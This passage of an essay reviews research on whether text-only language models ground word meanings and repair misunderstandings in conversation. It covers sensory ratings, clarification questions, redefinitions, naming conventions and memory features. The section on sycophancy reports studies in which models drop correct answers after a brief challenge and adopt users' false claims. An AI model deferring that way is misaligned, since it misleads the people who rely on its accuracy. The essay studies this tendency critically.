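The evidence that text isn't enough is stronger than the evidence that images account for the gains. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its images, and the companies did not publish the details of its training. Xu and colleagues cite a later model, DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4, as support for their conclusions. But DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, so its performance suggests that a model can make similar gains without images.

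### Newer models

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 newer models a similar test. The models rated how strongly they associated each of 751 nouns with 14 features, and the researchers correlated those ratings with people's. The sensory figures below combine colour, visual form, sound, touch, and taste and smell, while the movement figures cover only "self-motion".

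| Model | Input | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Text | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Text | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 3-VL 8B | Text and images | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text and images | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text and images | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Some text-only models now come close to people's ratings on the senses, which is surprising given the earlier results. Qwen 3 8B did much better than the related model that also takes images, so images are clearly not what made this possible. Models are still weak on movement, and some of the most capable ones score lowest on it. But the two studies used different words and questions, so comparing them doesn't give an exact measure of progress. A model can also get part of its correlation with people's ratings just by recognising that a lemon has a colour and justice doesn't.

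The best model's average over all 14 features was 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues give both 0.89 and 0.78 as the most one could expect given how much people agree with each other, so it isn't clear whether the best models are close to that limit.

The same models did much worse when they had to come up with features themselves. The researchers gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for four things that came to mind for each, such as "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" for "sympathy". They then counted how many answers concerned the senses and movement, feelings, or other people, and how many were only verbal associations. Across the nouns, the best model's counts correlated with people's at only 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Like the blind people who could name the colour of a fruit but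 didn't sort by it, the models could report a feature when asked about it but used it less otherwise.

A poor score on ratings may also partly reflect how a model uses the scale. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini. Although the model accepts images, its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight had almost no correlation with people's own (−0.08). They trained it further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 words. The correlation between its overall arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation in English to 0.58. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses alone also improved the model's arrangement of words by movement.

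The improvement carried over to another language and to features outside the training, so the model probably had much of the information already and learned from the ratings how to use it in its answers. But training on similar judgments in question-and-answer form helped very little with the ratings, which suggests that the model had learned a particular task. It gained no experience of what the words describe in either case, but received numbers from people who had that experience.

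### From answers about swans to swans

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) suggests a way to decide whether a model needs contact with the world. If researchers can't measure any difference between the concepts of a text-only model and those of a model with such contact, there is little basis for saying that the contact matters to the question at hand. This approach is reasonable for asking whether the two models explain how people behave in tests with words, but less helpful for asking what someone can do with a word. A text-only model whose ratings exactly matched people's would have shown excellent inferential competence, but the test would not have measured its referential competence.

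Ben could see the difference himself. Suppose he sends a text-only system the names of all 11,000 or so species of bird and asks which ones he would call swans. If it got every one right, he would have good evidence that its "swan" and his covered the same species. But to count the swans on the lake, it would need somebody to describe the birds. A friend blind from birth would also need help with silent birds, but could count the ones that called.

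The two abilities can still support each other. A model that reliably connects "white" with the colour code 255, 255, 255, as in Patel and Pavlick's tests, could apply the word to a bird if a camera supplied the code. Similarly, a blind person can find a matching shirt with a device that reads out colours. In both cases, the device lets the learner apply what they know about colour from language to coloured things. The model would need much more than colour from the camera, though, to tell a swan from a sheep.

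## Can a text-only system take part in corrective conversation?

A text-only system that knows a great deal about swans may still use the word "swan" differently from the person it is talking to. To repair this, the two need to do what Ann and Ben did in their letters: notice and signal the mismatch, offer and accept an anchor, change how one of them uses the word, and keep to the change. Whether the system's words refer to anything is a separate question. Most of the models researchers have tested also accept images, but the tests used only text, apart from some picture-matching games.

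### Learning while the weights stay fixed

A model computes the probabilities of each next word from the whole conversation so far and its *weights*, the internal numbers set during training. Ann's correction becomes part of the conversation, so the model can respond to it even though its weights stay the same. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. If Ben were talking to the same model at the same time, Ann's correction wouldn't affect the answers he got.

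Models learn more reliably in this way from a stated rule than from examples of use. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words such as "city" and "wing" on a hidden grid and gave models long sequences in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The models' internal states came to mirror the grid. The researchers then added examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and asked for the answer in a new case. On a grid of 16 words, the models whose internal states they could inspect were right only about 40% of the time. When the prompt stated each word's position, some of these models exceeded 75%. The strongest commercial models were better at working out the grid for themselves, but still not reliable. Ann should therefore tell a system what she means by "swan" rather than leave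 it to work this out from her diary.

### Three swans or five

Suppose Ann keeps a bird diary in which "swan" means any large white water bird. She copies an entry into a conversation with a text-only system: "On the lake, three with long curved necks and two with pouched bills, all large and white." She asks how many swans she saw, and the system, following ordinary English, says three.

Suppose instead that Ann keeps no diary and wants to use "swan" as other people do. She asks the system why the swan on her lake has a pouch under its bill. This time the system can correct her.

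| Step | Ann corrects the system | The system corrects Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She expected five | Texts about swans don't mention pouches |
| Signal | "That's not right" | "Could it have been a pelican?" |
| Offer an anchor | "In my diary, any large white water bird is a swan" | "Pelicans have a pouch and swans don't" |
| Accept | The system says it understands | Ann says "Oh, I see" |
| Update | It now counts five | She calls the bird a pelican |
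| Keep | It counts the next entry in the same way | She recognises the next pelican |

A text-only system's never having seen a bird matters most at the first step, noticing that two speakers mean different things. If Ann had written only that there were five swans on the lake, nothing in her message would have suggested that two of them had pouches. Ben would have noticed the pouches if he had been standing beside her, but not from a letter with the same words, so part of the system's difficulty comes from not being at the lake.

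Being limited to text also matters somewhat for offering an anchor. Ben can picture the two birds and find a difference that nobody has written down, perhaps in how they take off, while the system has to rely on differences that people have described. If Ann misjudges the length of a bird's neck, neither Ben nor the system can check it from a distance, but Ben could visit the lake. Signalling a problem, accepting an explanation and recounting the birds in a written entry require only words. Keeping to the change also requires only words, as long as Ann keeps describing the birds.

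### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

A text-only system may also miss a mismatch that sight would not have helped it catch. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list. Another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Without the definition, a model gave the wrong answer when asked whether the distributor must report use of a similar name that wasn't on the list. It answered correctly when given the definition.

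To test this more systematically, the researchers made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms were a mix of common words with new meanings, common words with their usual meanings, and invented words. The models answered multiple-choice questions about passages containing these terms without seeing the definitions.

| Kind of word | Errors by GPT-6 Astra | Errors by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
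|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

Familiar words caused the most trouble, presumably because the models fell back on the usual meanings. DeepSeek's stated confidence also did little to reveal its errors on redefined common words. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one had the lower confidence only about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Asking again didn't help much either, since DeepSeek repeated the same wrong answer ten times out of ten for 41% of its errors across all the questions.

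"Swan" wouldn't appear on most lists of words to watch out for. *Potentially Problematic Word Usages and How to Detect Them* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2025) surveys what makes a word likely to cause misunderstanding, including rarity, vagueness, having several senses and being politically charged. It suggests that a conversational system could avoid such words or ask about them. But "swan" is common and concrete, and a system that asked about every word like that would be unbearable. Ann and Ben went for years without noticing that they differed, so this failure isn't unique to machines.

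### Models seldom ask

Even when a model can recognise that a question has several meanings, it usually answers without asking which one the user has in mind. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60% to 80%, although they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When they simply asked the questions, typically more than 95% of the responses contained an answer. The models most inclined to ask for clarification, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

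These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later ones may ask more often. But *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes the same tendency. Asked "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets, a person would ask which one, while a model tends to pick one and answer.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for the same behaviour in records of real conversations. They had a language model label each turn, for example as a request for clarification or as a *repair*, where a user corrects a misunderstanding ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"). In conversations with chatbots, 6% of the users' turns clarified something, compared with 2% of the chatbots'. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did.

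For comparison, the researchers used conversations in which a person played the assistant. These human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, which makes the chatbots' low rate less damning. The two groups differed more in how often users then had to repair a misunderstanding, which was in 18% of their turns with chatbots and 3% with human assistants. The human assistants had narrower tasks, which may explain part of that gap. Early misunderstandings also tended to continue. In one set of chatbot conversations, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start and 30% if the user's previous turn had dealt with one.

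Shaikh and colleagues then collected 1,740 opening messages from real users, some of which needed a question in reply. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked a question in only 2.2% of the cases that needed one, though they almost always responded appropriately to the rest.

Training seems to be the main reason for this habit. Su and Cardie suggest that models learn not to signal ambiguity they have detected because people reward direct answers. Shaikh and colleagues built a program to predict which messages would lead to trouble and used it to decide when a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, should ask a question. The model's overall score rose to 54%, compared with an average of 23% for models without the program. *When to Ask, When to Answer* describes a way to train a separate component to decide when a question is worth asking, in a game that deducts 0.1 points per question.

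A system must also recognise when its partner is questioning a word. Garí Soler and colleagues trained a range of models to detect this in conversation transcripts. The models raised fewer false alarms than a search for set phrases like "what do you mean by", but they still missed a fair number of cases. The study did not test whether a chatbot would respond well when a word was questioned.

### Explaining a word and saying "I see"

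Models are much better at answering when somebody else asks. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make the right kind of move in a conversation. In some conversations, the user asks what a word means, requests an example or clarifies an earlier question with "No, I meant…". A basic set of 180 conversations covered nine such situations. The best models, two small ones from the Qwen family, made an acceptable move in 91% of the conversations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 85%. The score depends only on the type of move, so a model asked to define a swan would pass even if it wrongly said that a swan is a large white water bird with a pouch.

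Acceptance is harder to judge. Shaikh and colleagues found that chatbots often say things like "I understand" and that this can give users a false sense of being understood. To find out whether the system has understood her definition, Ann has to see how it uses the word next.

### One later sentence can undo a definition

Strong models follow a new meaning almost perfectly when somebody states it. Wu and Xiao gave familiar words new meanings in 1,244 test items, and GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them. In their tests with made-up vocabularies, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 70% to 97% when it was given the definition. It reached only 71% when asked to explain the term from its own knowledge and then use that explanation, so the information had to come from someone who knew the local meaning.

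In a smaller model, a new meaning can be fragile. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then to continue a sentence like "The cat chased the tiny gray". Over 870 word pairs, the average probability of the redefined word (here "letter") rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the ordinary word ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%. But adding a single sentence between the instruction and the sentence to be continued, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", made the ordinary word more likely than the redefined one again.

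Ann could cause the same trouble by writing "No swans today, only pelicans" after explaining her diary. But a person reading it might also conclude she had gone back to the ordinary meaning. The model's sensitivity to later use is a fault only if the model gives too much weight to a slip.

### Has the system revised its use, or only given in?

A sceptic may say that the system hasn't learned what Ann means and is only agreeing with her. Language models do give way to users who are wrong, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. According to *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), models often abandon a correct answer after a brief challenge.

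Whether the system should defer to Ann depends on what she has told it. It should accept what she says if she tells it that "swan" in her diary covers pelicans, because she is the authority on her diary. But if she says that zoologists put pelicans in the genus *Cygnus*, it should tell her she is wrong. A good test should include both kinds of claim.

It should also include birds that the correction didn't mention. Suppose Ann has told the system that any large white water bird counts as a swan, so the two with pouches count. She then describes four more birds without naming them and asks which count as swans in her diary.

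| New bird | Ordinary English | Ann's diary | A system that has only learned to count pelicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, white, long curved neck, orange bill with a black knob | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large, white, heavy farmyard goose on a pond | No | Yes | No |
| Large, black, long curved neck, red bill | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small brown duck | No | No | No |

The second and third birds distinguish a system that has adopted Ann's definition from one that has only added pelicans to its list. A system that tried to please her by calling everything a swan would get the last two wrong. Ann should also ask the same questions of a copy of the system that hasn't received the correction. If the copy gave the same answers, those answers couldn't be evidence of a revision. For this reason, her odd diary makes a better test than a correction towards ordinary English, where the system could get every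 bird right from its training.

A correct result would not show whether the system had adopted the definition as its own or was only applying it at Ann's request. But Ben applies the definition without adopting it whenever he reads her diary, and that is enough for him to know which birds she saw.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models exam questions they could answer correctly, along with a user's claim that a wrong answer was right. They told the models either that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would. The user's claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. The models also followed a false claim more often when its source was said to have a better record of accuracy. Their deference therefore looks more like trust in the prompt's contents than an attempt to please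 the user.

That makes it harder to remove sycophancy without also making the model ignore good corrections. In another test, the suggested answer was right half the time, and the researchers compared how often models adopted it when it came from a user and when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the trustworthy source's answer |
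|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 is much less sycophantic, but it would also ignore many corrections that it ought to accept. When the researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy from open-weight models, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. These figures come from exam questions about facts, so they don't show how readily either model would accept Ann's account of what she means by a word.

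### Shorter names for the same things

People who refer to the same thing repeatedly settle on a short name for it, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students did with "the ice skater". Models mostly haven't done this by themselves. Hua and Artzi's *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) found that in a game with images, even the best models didn't make their descriptions more efficient as the game went on, although some could follow a partner who did.

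The problem might have been that the models saw the pictures poorly, so *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) uses a text-only game. Both players have a list of four everyday items, such as a dustpan, and the speaker has to get the listener to choose one without naming it. Each item comes up six times. None of the standard models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, became more efficient, and their descriptions often got longer as the game went on.

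The researchers then trained two smaller models on examples, taken from 2,000 television scripts, of characters mentioning something at length and later referring to it briefly. After this training, Gemma's descriptions shrank from 42 characters to 31 over the six rounds, and Llama's from 48 to 42. People's descriptions shrank to 17, but that figure excludes more than a third of the participants, most of whom apparently thought they were supposed to change their descriptions each time.

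In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with images by having models play against each other. They trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that worked. In games with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter while its partners' success rose by about 15%. Training for success alone made the descriptions slightly longer, and training for brevity alone made them harder to understand. Models have no penalty for extra words unless someone adds one, which may explain why they don't otherwise shorten their descriptions.

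But agreement doesn't require short names. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs play 50 rounds with ten tangram pictures, swapping roles after each round. Each pair was made up of two people, two copies of GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5.

| Pair | Right choices at first | Right choices at the end | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
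| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 at the end |

The two copies of GPT-5 came to agree almost perfectly by repeating long descriptions. Being the same model gave them an advantage, but they were wrong nearly half the time at first, so they can't have started with the same descriptions for everything. In the mixed pairs, people often proposed names that GPT-5 didn't adopt. People mostly compared the figures to things ("the ice skater"), while GPT-5 listed triangles and squares. When the researchers told GPT-5 to use short comparisons, its descriptions were about as short as people's, but the mixed pairs still made more mistakes than pairs of people.

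Because these games used pictures, some of the difficulty may come from how GPT-5 interprets images. Reusing a partner's words is also weak evidence of an agreement with that partner. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), another study with images, points out that models may repeat words only because the task and their training favour those words. People tend to associate an agreed name with a particular partner, and *From partners to populations* (2021) notes that they don't necessarily use it with someone new.

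### From one tangram to the next

Two people can agree on a name for one picture without agreeing on what else it applies to. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's agreements extend to pictures they haven't discussed. Partners in 151 pairs separately described 20 tangrams, played a matching game using ten other tangrams, and then described the first 20 again. Their descriptions of those 20 became more alike, and people reused more of their wording from the game for figures that looked more like the ones in it.

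The change was small, about 0.03 on a measure of similarity whose maximum is 1. It was probably larger for figures resembling those that had come up repeatedly in the game than for figures resembling those that had come up once. Still, this is some evidence that two people who agree on "the ice skater" also agree more than before about which other figures to call ice skaters. The study measured how they described new figures, not where they would stop using a name. Ann's four new birds also test whether agreement extends to new cases, but she has stated a definition, and the birds are described rather than pictured.

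Agreement can also come from the human adopting the system's usage. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews evidence that people put more effort into being understood when they think their partner has a weaker command of the language. In one experiment, people reused a computer's words more often if its start-up screen presented it as basic rather than advanced. If Ann thinks her system is limited, she may start using "swan" in its sense to make things easier. The two would then agree on how many swans were on the lake, but the system would have learned nothing about her diary, and the word would still have a different sense in her older entries.

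Models can even agree on names that stand for nothing. In Ashery and colleagues' *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), pairs of models drawn from a larger population repeatedly chose a name from a list and earned points if they chose the same one. The names were mostly single letters. Whole populations settled on one name without central direction, but they often favored particular names. Given X and Y, they chose X in all 40 runs, and given F and J, they chose F in 24. Given the whole alphabet, they settled on A. The models coordinated successfully without having any object to agree or disagree about.

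### What remains when the conversation ends

If Ann starts a new conversation, her correction is no longer in the input and the system goes back to counting three swans. Many assistants now have a memory feature to prevent this. *PersistBench* (2026) describes how the assistant saves short statements about the user as text and puts them before the next conversation. If *M* is the set of saved statements and *q* is Ann's new question, the model computes *f*_θ(*M* followed by *q*). The weights are still the same, and the model processes "Ann uses 'swan' for any large white water bird" as if someone had just typed it.

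A system can also apply a saved definition where it doesn't belong, which is one of the problems *PersistBench* tests for. If Ann asked for help with a zoology essay, the system might count pelicans as swans because of a note about her diary.

A saved statement can remain in a system's memory after it stops being true. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested two memory products on a conversation in which Alice, an employee, becomes an administrator. When the same session mentioned that her promotion had been reversed, both products recorded the reversal. When the session didn't mention the reversal, both still confidently recorded her as an administrator. Even a correction that reaches the memory doesn't always last. *KEEPER* (2026) follows a software agent whose notes wrongly placed it in a bathroom. The agent corrected the notes to say it was in the kitchen, but the recorded location later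 became wrong again.

*STALE* (2026) examines notes that become wrong without anything contradicting them directly. Suppose the system had saved "Ann saw three swans on 4 May" before she explained her diary. Her explanation doesn't mention 4 May, so the system has to work out that this note needs changing too, and it may no longer have the information to change it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that when a memory keeps a conclusion but discards the material behind it, the model can't apply a later correction and confidently repeats the old answer. If the system had saved Ann's original entry, with its three long necks and two pouched bills, it could count again and get five.
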